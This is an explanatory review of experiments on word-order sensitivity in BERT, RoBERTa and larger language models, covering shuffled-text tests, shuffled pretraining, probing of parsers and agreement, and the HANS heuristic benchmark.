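In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT. For each model, they took items it had answered correctly, with equal numbers for each of the two possible answers, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each item. On five of the six two-answer tasks, between 75 and 90 per cent of the correct predictions stayed the same. On the sixth, CoLA, 51 per cent did, which is about chance.

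Those percentages overstate how much the models retained, because a model that guessed at random on every shuffled sentence would keep 50 per cent of its predictions. Measured from that baseline, the models kept about half of their advantage over chance on RTE (75.7 per cent of predictions) and about four-fifths on QNLI (89.4 per cent). The other sentence in each pair stayed intact, which may have helped.

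Pham and colleagues looked for the surface cues behind these numbers. In film reviews, the polarity of the single most influential word predicted at least 60 per cent of the labels. For QNLI, they examined RoBERTa's 144 attention heads, the components that let a Transformer relate one word to another. They found 15 that link matching words in the question and the answer, wherever those words stand. When they switched off these 15 heads, accuracy on previously correct items fell to 75.5 per cent, compared with 97.0 per cent when they switched off 15 random heads.

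They also swapped only two nouns in a sentence. A question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions became *How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?*, and RoBERTa still classified the same passage as answering it, with 99 per cent confidence. Across QNLI, 94 per cent of predictions stayed the same after such swaps. Not every swap changes the correct answer, but this one plainly does, and the altered question is still grammatical.

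### "UnNatural Language Inference"

Sinha and colleagues shuffled both sentences of each inference pair 100 times, leaving no word in its original position. They first worked out how three hypothetical models would respond. Model A treats every scrambled sentence as meaningless and answers "neutral". Model B cannot interpret the scrambled sentence and picks a label at random. Model C ignores the scrambling and gives the same answer as for the original pair, as a bag-of-words model must.

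Their most quoted result is that a large version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, correctly labelled at least one shuffled version of 98.7 per cent of the items. This figure is less impressive beside what the imaginary models would score. Model B guesses, with a one-in-three chance of being right on each shuffle. Its chance of missing all 100 is (2/3) to the power of 100, or about 1 in 400 quadrillion, so it would score 100 per cent. Model C, whose answers never change, would score its ordinary accuracy, which for RoBERTa is 90.6 per cent.

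| | At least one of 100 shuffles correct | Average share of shuffles correct, on items first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (always neutral) | about 33% | about 33% |
| Model B (guesses) | 100% | about 33% |
| Model C (bag of words, RoBERTa's accuracy) | 90.6% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 98.7% | 70.7% |

The headline number therefore can't be used to tell a model that ignores word order from one that guesses. If anything, it is evidence against RoBERTa ignoring word order, because RoBERTa gets above 90.6 only by changing its answer on items it first got wrong.

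The right-hand column is more informative. For items that RoBERTa had answered correctly in their normal order, it kept the correct label on an average of 70.7 per cent of shuffles. This is a little over halfway between the rate expected from guessing and the 100 per cent expected from a model that ignores word order. The same average could arise if RoBERTa kept the correct label under every shuffle for some items and guessed on the others. Older and less accurate networks were less sensitive to word order. InferSent, a recurrent network, had 65.8 per cent accuracy on MNLI and kept the correct label on 84.2 per cent of shuffles. Results on a Chinese inference dataset were similar, with 72.6 per cent for RoBERTa.

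Sinha and colleagues conclude that people do much worse than RoBERTa on scrambled pairs. They asked two experts in inference, one of them a linguist, to label 200 such pairs, and the experts got 58.1 and 37.8 per cent right. But the researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score on this set was 100 per cent by construction. A fairer comparison uses the half of the set that came from items RoBERTa could answer in normal order. The experts got 64.9 and 41.1 per cent on that half, while RoBERTa averaged 70.7 over all shuffles of such items. The better expert was only 5.8 points behind, although even this comparison may favour the experts, who saw only shuffles that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. With just two participants, whose scores differed by more than 20 points, the experiment is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

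In another experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa again, this time training it to be maximally unsure about scrambled pairs. The share of items with at least one correctly labelled shuffle dropped from 98.4 to 32.8 per cent, about what Model A would score, while accuracy on normal MNLI went from 90.5 to 90.8 per cent. Pham and colleagues got a similar result by first training RoBERTa to detect swapped words. Its sensitivity to shuffling rose by half or more, and its average accuracy changed by about a point at most. Two models can therefore have the same benchmark score but react to scrambled text in opposite ways.

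### What follows, and what doesn't

BoW-BERT shows that a model can do well on MNLI or QNLI without the order of the words. It does not follow that ordinary BERT ignores order. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, showed how this kind of inference can fail. They took SNLI items that a simple model could answer from the second sentence alone, or from words and short word sequences, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. In one item, a girl walked an ox through a green field, which contradicted the claim that she was riding it in a desert. The rewritten version has her riding the ox through the Sahara, which makes the claim true.

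A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI, with its cues left in, got at least 76 per cent of the rewritten items right in five of the six kinds of label change, and 42 per cent in the sixth, from neutral to entailment. It had learned to use the first sentence even though it could often have found the right label without it. But Srikanth and Rudinger changed the words of the first sentence, so their result doesn't show whether the model used word order.

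The best evidence on word order comes from Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*. They fine-tuned BERT on normal text, then tested it on normal sentences, randomly shuffled sentences, and shuffled sentences that a program had tried to put back in order. The program cuts a shuffled sentence into pieces and rearranges them, keeps the new order if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability, and repeats until the probability stops improving. The last column adds BoW-BERT for comparison. The two studies tested on different parts of GLUE, so small differences between their results are not meaningful.

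| Task | Intact | Shuffled at test only | Shuffled, then reordered using GPT-2 | BoW-BERT (shuffled in fine-tuning too) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 14.3 |

When tested on shuffled text, BERT loses 18 points on MNLI if it was trained on normal text and about 4 if it was trained on shuffled text. So the normally trained model does depend on word order, even though the task hardly requires it. Some of the 18 points may reflect unfamiliarity with scrambled English, but a model that didn't use word order would have lost nothing.

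### The reply that models unscramble the sentence

Those who take high scores as evidence of syntax have a good answer to BoW-BERT. A reader given *chased cat the mouse a* can guess the original sentence and then understand it in the ordinary way. BoW-BERT was pretrained on normal text, so it may have learned grammar that lets it do the same. If it restores the word order in this way, it is using syntax to pass the test.

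The first argument for this reply is that the original order can usually be recovered from the shuffled words. Whitammer and colleagues gave GPT-2 the previous seven tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text in no particular order, after some normal context. In 83 per cent of cases it rated the true order the most probable of the 5,040 possible ones. For most unpunctuated Wikipedia sentences of fewer than 20 words, human raters judged the program's reordering similar or identical in meaning to the original. On CoLA, a test of grammar, GPT-2's reordering restores two-thirds of the score, as the table shows. But recovering the order took a system that knows English word order.

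Scrambling a sentence also seems to do less harm when its original order can be recovered. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained the language model T5 to restore shuffled sentences. It succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time on sentences such as *Sam throws the rock*, where only one noun can sensibly be the thrower, and 50.6 per cent on sentences such as *Sam beats John*, where either noun could be the subject. They then measured, for seven tasks, how much of the original order can be inferred from the shuffled words. RoBERTa tended to keep its answer after shuffling when more of the order could be inferred. The effect varied widely, from almost nothing on SST-2 to a steep slope on the question-answering task BoolQ, and the interval around the overall estimate (−0.09 to 3.67) just includes zero. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that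 word order is redundant when agreement or plausibility already settles who did what. A model could exploit that redundancy without reconstructing the sentence.

For a third piece of evidence, Sinha and colleagues recorded which parts of speech usually appear near each word. They found that Transformers accept a shuffled sentence more often when its words have their usual kinds of neighbours. The older networks showed no such pattern. This fits the idea that Transformers piece together fragments of structure, though it is only a correlation.

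The drop from 83.7 to 65.5 counts against the reply. If normally trained BERT put sentences back in order internally, its score would not rise by 14 points when GPT-2 reorders them. Reordering with GPT-2 also took a lot of computation. On a set of 2,416 newspaper sentences, the search scored 67 million candidate strings, nearly 28,000 per sentence, whereas BERT reads its input once.

The noun swaps are even harder to explain by unscrambling, because the swapped sentences are already grammatical. A model that worked out the structure of the question about Apollo managing the Phillips missions should have classified it as a different question. The 15 word-matching heads offer a simpler explanation than the possibility that the model corrects implausible sentences to plausible ones, as people sometimes do. Pham and colleagues switched these heads off and confirmed that RoBERTa relies on them.

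Unscrambling can therefore explain only a small part of a normally trained BERT's performance on shuffled text. It is less clear how much it explains for BoW-BERT, which was trained on whole datasets of shuffled text and could have learned to unscramble them. BoW-BERT's scores are also very close to those that GPT-2's reordering makes possible. This might mean that BoW-BERT rebuilds sentences, or just that the words contain a certain amount of information and both methods extract most of it.

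This uncertainty limits how much one can claim. Models that cannot rebuild a sentence, such as those that sum word vectors, reach about 65 per cent on MNLI, while BoW-BERT reaches 80. The 15-point difference might come from a richer knowledge of words or from a knowledge of grammar, and we can't tell which by shuffling the test. To find out, one would have to pretrain a model on shuffled text.

People depend on word order less than the debate sometimes assumes. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) cites recordings in which the brain's language areas responded about the same way to sentences with only local scrambling as to normal ones. The paper argues that how sensitive people and models are to word order depends on the task and on how far the words have moved.

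### Larger models and scrambled text

All the models discussed so far date from 2021 or earlier. Several later experiments test much larger models on scrambled text, but most of them measure something else.

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled the letters inside each word and asked models to restore the text. GPT-4 removed 95 per cent of the errors, even when every word was fully scrambled. The words stayed in their original order, so the task tests spelling, and GPT-4 could use that order to restore the text.

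OrderProbe is a closer test of the unscrambling reply. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) took 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order, and presented every possible scrambling. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, restored the correct order between 12 and 31 per cent of the time when they answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 20 to 62 per cent, while one small model got worse. People scored between 46.5 and 88.6 per cent, depending on the script.

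The models often explained what an expression meant while getting its order wrong. This is weak evidence against the unscrambling reply, since it suggests that a model can work out a meaning without first restoring the form. But a four-character idiom is closer to a single vocabulary item than to a sentence, and a model that fails to write out the right order may still use it. Low scores on OrderProbe, which measures exact restoration, don't conflict with high scores in BoW-BERT, which measures success at a task that may not require restoration.

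In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the words of three large models' own written reasoning and tested whether the models could still find an answer. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.7 per cent with its reasoning intact and 89.7 with the words shuffled, and OLMo-3.1 went from 78.0 to 77.7. GPT-OSS fell from 91.3 to 62.2. On programming problems all three did far worse, and OLMo dropped from 55.9 per cent to almost zero. The mathematical answers are whole numbers that usually appear somewhere in the reasoning, and hiding the digits brought accuracy to zero. The models can still pick a number out of shuffled words, which requires little understanding of sentences, but a program has to be written in the right order.

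The experiment on larger models that most resembles Pham and colleagues' tested understanding of implied meanings, such as irony and indirect requests. The experimenters scrambled the words of each short story but left the question and answer options intact. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) reports that the best models kept reasonable accuracy on most of the tasks, with metaphor the main exception. Nobody tested people on the scrambled stories, so it is unclear how close a human reader would come to the models' accuracy. The models were also not trained on scrambled stories, so the result may understate how well the tasks can be done from the words alone.

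More recent evidence suggests that large models do register word order when they have it. One can compare two models by checking whether they treat the same pairs of sentences as similar. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures this agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. It reports 0.47 when both models read normal sentences, 0.44 when one reads paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one reads the original words in scrambled order, which is hardly better than for a plain list of words. At the first layer, a scrambled sentence resembles the original more than a paraphrase does, but in later layers the paraphrase comes closer and the scrambled version falls behind. Hessel and Schofield had also found that BERT and RoBERTa grow more sensitive to order in their later layers. However, a model can register order in this way and still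 answer a benchmark question from the words alone.

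## Training a model on scrambled text

BoW-BERT scored about 15 points higher on MNLI than models that only sum word vectors, but this lead may have come from grammar that BERT learned from normal sentences in pretraining. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) largely removed that possibility by shuffling the pretraining text as well.

### The experiment

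They pretrained RoBERTa-base, a network with 125 million parameters, from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. For each version of the text they trained three copies, and each copy took 64 graphics processors up to three days. In the harshest version, a program moved every word of a sentence to a new position. In milder versions it first joined neighbouring words into runs of two, three or four, then shuffled the runs along with any leftover words. One Wikipedia sentence came out like this:

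- Normal: *All species of "Datura" are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers.*
- Single words shuffled: *seeds and species of poisonous, "Datura" their are All flowers. especially*
- Four-word runs shuffled: *flowers. poisonous, species of "Datura" are All especially their seeds and*

The network still had to fill in hidden words. With fully shuffled text, it had to rely mostly on which words tend to appear in the same sentence. For example, *poisonous* is a better guess than *mortgage* when the surrounding words include *species*, *seeds* and *flowers*, whatever their order.

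Three control models received even less information. One was trained on normal text but had no position signal in pretraining or fine-tuning, so it could not distinguish different orders of the same words. Another was pretrained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes any connection between the words in a sentence. The third had random weights and no pretraining. Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on normal task data and tested them on normal sentences.

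| Task | Normal text | Four-word runs shuffled | Single words shuffled | No position signal | Words drawn by frequency | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
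| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| PAWS (paraphrases with nearly the same words) | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Average | 88.7 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 71.0 | 70.1 | 67.3 |

Fully shuffling the text lowers the average score by 3.3 points, and shuffling four-word runs lowers it by 1.3. The controls score 17.7 to 21.3 points below the normal model. Compared with random weights, pretraining on normal text adds 21.3 points, and pretraining on fully shuffled text adds 18.0, or 84 per cent as much. The table omits CoLA, the test of grammar, because its results are too unstable to use. The normal model averaged 52 on it, with a standard deviation of 21 between fine-tuning runs.

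Sinha and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears on BoW-BERT, in which they shuffled the fine-tuning and test sentences too. The normally pretrained model scored 80.0 per cent on MNLI, and the model pretrained on fully shuffled text scored 79.8. On QNLI the shuffled model was slightly ahead, by 88.2 to 87.5. If a normally pretrained model does unscramble sentences internally, doing so gives it little or no advantage on these two tasks. The 15 points must therefore come almost entirely from something a network can learn without normal sentences.

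### The distributional explanation

According to Sinha and colleagues, the model relies on information about which words occur together. This idea goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in the 1950s and is known as the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. An earlier program, word2vec, learned word vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. Replacing its small window with the whole sentence, and its simple comparison of two vectors with a deep network, gives roughly BERT. Ian Tenney and colleagues offered a rival account in 2019, arguing that BERT "rediscovers the classical NLP pipeline", the traditional sequence of steps that includes tagging parts of speech and parsing.

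On the distributional account, sentence boundaries matter a lot. When the experimenters mixed words across blocks of several sentences, the average loss tripled to 9.9 points. As Chen and colleagues argue, word order within a sentence often repeats what the words already convey. That would explain why scrambling words within a sentence does so little harm.

Before fine-tuning, the shuffled and normal models differ much more than their GLUE scores suggest. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each word, expressed as a number of equally likely choices. On normal sentences, it was about 2 for the normal model and above 200 for the fully shuffled one. Normal models clearly use word order for the task they were pretrained on. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that two multilingual relatives of BERT and RoBERTa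 lost 91 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at predicting hidden words when the order of the surrounding words was scrambled.

### What fine-tuning restores

A model pretrained on shuffled text learns to use word order when it is fine-tuned on normal text. After this fine-tuning, shuffling the test sentences lowers the fully shuffled model's accuracy from 82.6 to 76.7 per cent on MNLI and from 89.7 to 62.9 per cent on PAWS. When the fine-tuning data were also shuffled, the model scored only 73.3 per cent on normal PAWS sentences, so it learned most of what it needed to know about word order for that test from the PAWS training examples.

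A fine-tuned score is a poor guide to what pretraining contributed, since a large fine-tuning set can teach a model what pretraining didn't. To look for that contribution, Sinha and colleagues measured how efficiently each model learned from small samples, increasing from 64 examples to 10,000. Normal pretraining had a consistent advantage, which was large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. Results from few or no fine-tuning examples are therefore better evidence of whether pretraining taught a model syntax.

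### A parser and a verb give different answers

Two tests that don't use fine-tuning gave opposite impressions of the same models. In one, the experimenters trained a small parser on each model's internal states, using about 40,000 hand-parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank. The score is the share of words that the parser attaches to the right word, such as a subject to its verb. In the other, they hid the verb in Wikipedia sentences like *the keys to the cabinet are*, with at least one noun between subject and verb, and checked whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. This test required no further training, and guessing would score 50%.

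| Pretraining text | Parser | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Four-word runs shuffled | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Single words shuffled | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 80.1 | 65.4 |

The four-word model has nearly all the syntax of the normal one if measured by the parser's score, but very little if measured by agreement. The bottom row helps explain why. The network in that row never saw a real sentence, so it can't have learned how sentences are built, yet a parser trained on its states is right 80.1 per cent of the time. Those 80 points must come from the parser's own training and the identity of the words. With a more powerful parser, every model scored between 95.4 and 95.9, and the fully shuffled one scored highest.

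Only the seven points between 80.1 and 87.0 can be evidence about normal pretraining. The four-word model still gets about 80 per cent of that range, so the parser's training isn't the whole explanation. The rest of the explanation is probably the distance between linked words. Many links in a sentence join close neighbours, such as an adjective and its noun, and shuffling four-word runs leaves many of these intact, but the agreement sentences always put something between the subject and its verb.

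Results on artificial sentences support this. When the verb directly follows its subject, the four-word model picks the right form 88.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the normal model. When a clause separates them, as in *the author that the critics admire writes*, the scores are 61.3 and 90.0 per cent. Even the fully shuffled model scores 86.0 per cent on the simple sentences. These contain only one noun, so a plural noun anywhere in the sentence reliably indicates a plural verb.

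The agreement test also has weaknesses. The frequency model's score of 65.4 is an accident, since it gives the two verb forms almost equal probabilities, while the normal model's probabilities differ by more than 20 percentage points. The shuffled models had also never processed complete normal sentences before this test, whereas the parser had thousands of them to adjust to, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the shuffled models' failure.

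The normal model's score of 91.2 does not come from syntax alone either. On grammatical nonsense, where random words of the same kind replace the originals, it averages 68.7 and the four-word model averages 69.5. Part of that tie comes from sentences with two misleading nouns, and there are probably very few of these, since their scores move in steps of a ninth. But the models are also about equal with one misleading noun (72.8 and 71.5), and the normal model leads clearly only when there is none (79.4 to 63.8). Some of its success on Wikipedia must therefore depend on familiar combinations of words.

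So researchers need to compare a high parser score with the score from a network that can't have the relevant information. They also need to check that a model with a high agreement score didn't get its answers from meaning or familiarity.

### How word order leaks through the shuffle

The model trained on fully shuffled text beat the model without position signals by 14 points on average, even though position signals should be useless when a word's position is almost unrelated to its role. Mostafa Abdou, Vinit Ravishankar and colleagues argue in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that this happened because the shuffled text still held traces of the original order.

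They first checked whether the released models represent word order. A simple classifier predicted which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using the model's internal states for those words. It was right 80 to 82 per cent of the time with the normal model, 65 to 72 with the fully shuffled one, and 50 to 53 with the one that had no position signal. These results are limited evidence that the models learned syntax, because a network can track where words are in its input without learning which word orders are normal in English.

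The most important trace comes from the order of two processing steps. Before RoBERTa reads a text, a program splits the rarer words into pieces, so that *moonflowers* might become *moon* and *flowers*. Sinha's team shuffled the words before this split, which kept the pieces of each word together and in order. A network with position signals can learn to use the positions beside a hidden piece to help predict it. Abdou and colleagues found that attention in the model trained on fully shuffled text favoured neighbouring positions, even in the first layer.

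A random shuffle also leaves some neighbouring words together by chance. On average, about one pair per sentence stays intact, whatever the sentence's length, and in a short sentence that is a large share of the pairs. The shuffled *Datura* sentence kept two, *seeds and* and *species of*.

Sentence length gives the model a little more information about word position, even if one shuffles pieces of words instead of whole words. *Thank* occurs mostly in short sentences, and only long sentences have a fortieth position, so some words are more likely at certain positions. Abdou and colleagues isolated this effect by training small networks on random words. The networks' position signals developed structure only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

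Sinha and colleagues also worried that the network could recover the original word order by learning to undo a repeated shuffle. Their program used one random seed for the whole text, so it may have shuffled all sentences of the same length in the same way. When they pretrained again with varied seeds, the MNLI score moved only from 82.6 to 82.9. This is some evidence that the original result didn't depend on a repeated shuffle, but it isn't decisive, because the paper describes the change in two ways, and in one of them each fifth of the text still had a single seed.

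This work does not show how many GLUE points these leaks add. Abdou and colleagues studied the effect of shuffling pieces in tiny networks trained on 100,000 sentences, and they never fine-tuned those networks. Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024) write in *Word Order and World Knowledge* that Abdou's team found that shuffling pieces sharply lowers performance on later tasks, but Abdou's team ran no such test.

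The leaks may matter mainly because they prepare a network for fine-tuning. Just before fine-tuning, Abdou and colleagues added new position signals to the model that had none, and its scores on five GLUE tasks didn't improve, apart from a small gain on MNLI that random noise also produced. A network seems to need to learn to use positions during pretraining before fine-tuning can teach it how English uses word order. Word pieces and chance neighbours could be enough to teach a network to use positions.

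### Tasks that lose more

Abdou and colleagues also fine-tuned the released models on seven tasks from SuperGLUE and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. The table gives F1, a score that balances missed answers against wrong ones, for CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD, and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | What the model must decide | Normal | Four-word runs shuffled | Single words shuffled | No position signal |
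|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Which answers fit a passage | 67.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| COPA | Which cause or effect is more plausible | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 67.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a passage | 77.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
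| CB | Whether a speaker is committed to an embedded claim | 88.2 | 87.9 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| ReCoRD | Which name completes a statement about a passage | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

Full shuffling lowers scores by less than two points on the first two tasks and by an average of 8.1 points on the other six. Even on MultiRC, shuffling does more harm than the F1 score reflects, because the share of questions with every answer right falls from 21.9 to 15.0 per cent.

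The pronoun puzzles show most clearly why order matters. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", either man could explain a theory, so a reader can't tell from the words alone who *he* is. The reader has to know that Sid is the subject of *explained*, which English shows by word order. On WSC, the fully shuffled model does no better than the model without position signals, so it has lost the whole benefit of normal pretraining. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were also filtered to remove items that simple cues could solve, which may be why shuffling hurts there.

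Still, these results don't make the tasks good tests of syntax in general. The normal model is only 13 points above guessing on WinoGrande. On ReCoRD, which has the largest drop, the fully shuffled model keeps three-quarters of the normal model's lead over the model without position signals.

### Which conclusions survive

The conclusion about GLUE still holds. A model whose pretraining removed most of English word order scores 82.6 per cent on MNLI, so a score in the low eighties is almost no evidence that pretraining taught a model syntax. The word order left in the scrambled text weakens this conclusion only if a few word pieces and chance neighbours are enough to teach English grammar. The fully shuffled model's score of 59 per cent on agreement is evidence that they are not.

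The distributional explanation also holds for most of what pretraining adds on these tasks, if "distributional" includes some local word order. Four-word runs contain a lot of grammar, so the four-word model's small losses are little evidence of whether a network can do without it. The fully shuffled model is the relevant test of that question.

Sinha and colleagues went too far in writing that their results "overwhelmingly support" the claim that word order doesn't matter in pretraining if a model can learn it in fine-tuning. Every model in the SuperGLUE comparison was fine-tuned on normal text, and the one pretrained on fully shuffled text still did much worse on several tasks. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary RoBERTa lacks syntax, and the agreement results suggest that normal pretraining teaches something that shuffled text doesn't.

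### Later experiments

Two later studies of shuffled pretraining are consistent with the original result but provide little further evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues tested the released models on analogies such as *Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA* and found only slight differences between normal and shuffled pretraining. But the model trained on words drawn by frequency did about as well, and it could not have learned which city belongs to which country, so the test can't be measuring much knowledge of the world. In *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022), small models pretrained on shuffled text roughly matched normal ones at tasks that need no sentence structure, such as spotting palindromes.

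Models that predict the next word are harder to assess, and the relevant experiments mostly measure how well they predict text, not how well they do on understanding tasks. In *Mission* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on altered versions of about 100 million words of English. They shuffled word pieces instead of whole words, which removes the largest source of leaked order information. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, shuffles that were the same for every sentence of a given length came next, and shuffles within windows of three pieces stayed close to normal English. Removing the position signal didn't change the main findings, but Chang and Bergen note that these models can learn word order without that signal.

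The pattern holds beyond English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found normal text easier to learn than every shuffled version in all the languages tested except Italian, where swaps within two-word windows made no significant difference. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (2026), Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues trained small models on ten European languages. Shuffling word pieces hurt more than shuffling whole words, especially in languages with more pieces per word, such as Finnish. This fits Abdou's point that intact words preserve useful order.

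But perplexity can exaggerate the harm of a random shuffle. Ten different words have 3.6 million possible orders, and no model can predict which one a random shuffle will produce. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, found a pattern consistent with this in Qwen2.5 models. For a fixed reordering that moves every second piece to the end, the extra perplexity shrank from 13.3 per cent in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 10.1 per cent in the largest (14 billion). For random shuffling, it grew from 33.6 to 39.3 per cent. These models had already been pretrained on normal text, so the experiment measures how well they adapt to a new order and doesn't show what they would have learned from altered text alone. The closest equivalent of the RoBERTa experiment would be to pretrain a next-word model on randomly shuffled pieces and then fine-tune it on MNLI.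 Kallini and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on MNLI.

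## Tests on which a surface rule and a syntactic rule disagree

A researcher can test whether a model uses syntax or a specific surface rule by writing items on which the surface rule gives the wrong answer and syntax gives the right one. A model that follows that surface rule should fail, but one that follows a different surface rule may still pass. This possibility has made several such tests harder to interpret.

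### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the second sentence repeats material from the first. They wrote a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to check for three versions of this rule.

| Surface rule | What it assumes a sentence entails | Item on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
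| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from its words | *The doctor was paid by the actor*, so *the doctor paid the actor* |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | *The doctor near the actor danced*, so *the actor danced* |
| Constituent | Any complete unit of its parse tree | *If the artist slept, the actor ran*, so *the artist slept* |

Learning these rules would help a model label MNLI's training pairs correctly. The training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right for 89 per cent of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks. A model could handle those by also learning that a missing *not* means contradiction.

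HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. Each surface rule gives the right answer on half of the pairs that test it. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that stay plausible when the subject and object are swapped, because a model could reject an implausible sentence such as *the book read the student* without looking at the first sentence. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

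"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI, then retrained each on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same templates. Decomposable Attention matches words across the two sentences and ignores their order, so it serves as a baseline without syntax. ESIM is a recurrent network, and SPINN receives a parse tree along with each sentence. The last three columns show accuracy on the items where each rule gives the wrong answer, with an arrow between the figures before and after the extra training.

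| Model | MNLI (before) | Overlap rule wrong | Subsequence rule wrong | Constituent rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 1 → 26 | 2 → 74 | 3 → 100 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 → 100 | 2 → 100 | 1 → 100 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 → 90 | 6 → 100 | 11 → 100 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 → 100 | 4 → 100 | 16 → 100 |

Before the extra training, all four models answered "entailment" almost every time. They were therefore right on at least 95 per cent of the items where a surface rule gives the correct answer, and wrong on most of the others. BERT's average over the whole of HANS, about 55 per cent, is close to chance because it combines these two results. BERT scored zero on pairs that exchange subject and object, such as *the judge called the lawyer* and *the lawyer called the judge*. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, with 76 per cent correct against 97 for three linguists, but their errors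 fell evenly on both kinds of item, so they were evidently not following the overlap rule.

Not all of these failures bear on syntax. A model that strictly followed the constituent rule would need a parse tree to do so, but it would be missing the meaning of words like *if*, *probably* and *said*. The overlap items most directly test whether a model uses sentence structure to work out who did what.

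### Was the data or the model at fault?

McCoy and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the training data. Yoav Goldberg had already found that the same version of BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. Fine-tuning on a comparatively small dataset is unlikely to have destroyed that ability. More probably, MNLI contained too little evidence that the difference matters for inference. The extra pairs, equal to about 8 per cent of MNLI, corrected this, and BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI moved only from 84.1 to 84.4. The model's design also played some part, since SPINN did better than ESIM on two of the three rules after training on the same data.

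In Kulmizev and Nivre's terms, the original failure shows that BERT *does* not use word order reliably after training on MNLI, and the retraining shows that it *can*. Neither result shows what BERT learned in pretraining. ESIM also reached 100 per cent without such pretraining, so BERT's perfect score does not by itself prove that it learned syntax from ordinary text.

The bag-of-words model's results count equally against that reading. After retraining, it scored 74 per cent on the subsequence pairs where the surface rule fails and 100 per cent on the equivalent constituent pairs. It stayed above 90 per cent on the pairs where the rules hold, so its overall accuracy was about 86 per cent on the subsequence set and 98 per cent on the constituent set. Each template has its own characteristic words, and a model can learn that *unless* or *probably* goes with "not entailed" without using the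 word's position in the sentence. The model scored only 60 per cent on the overlap set, so that is the only part of HANS on which a high score after such training clearly requires word order.

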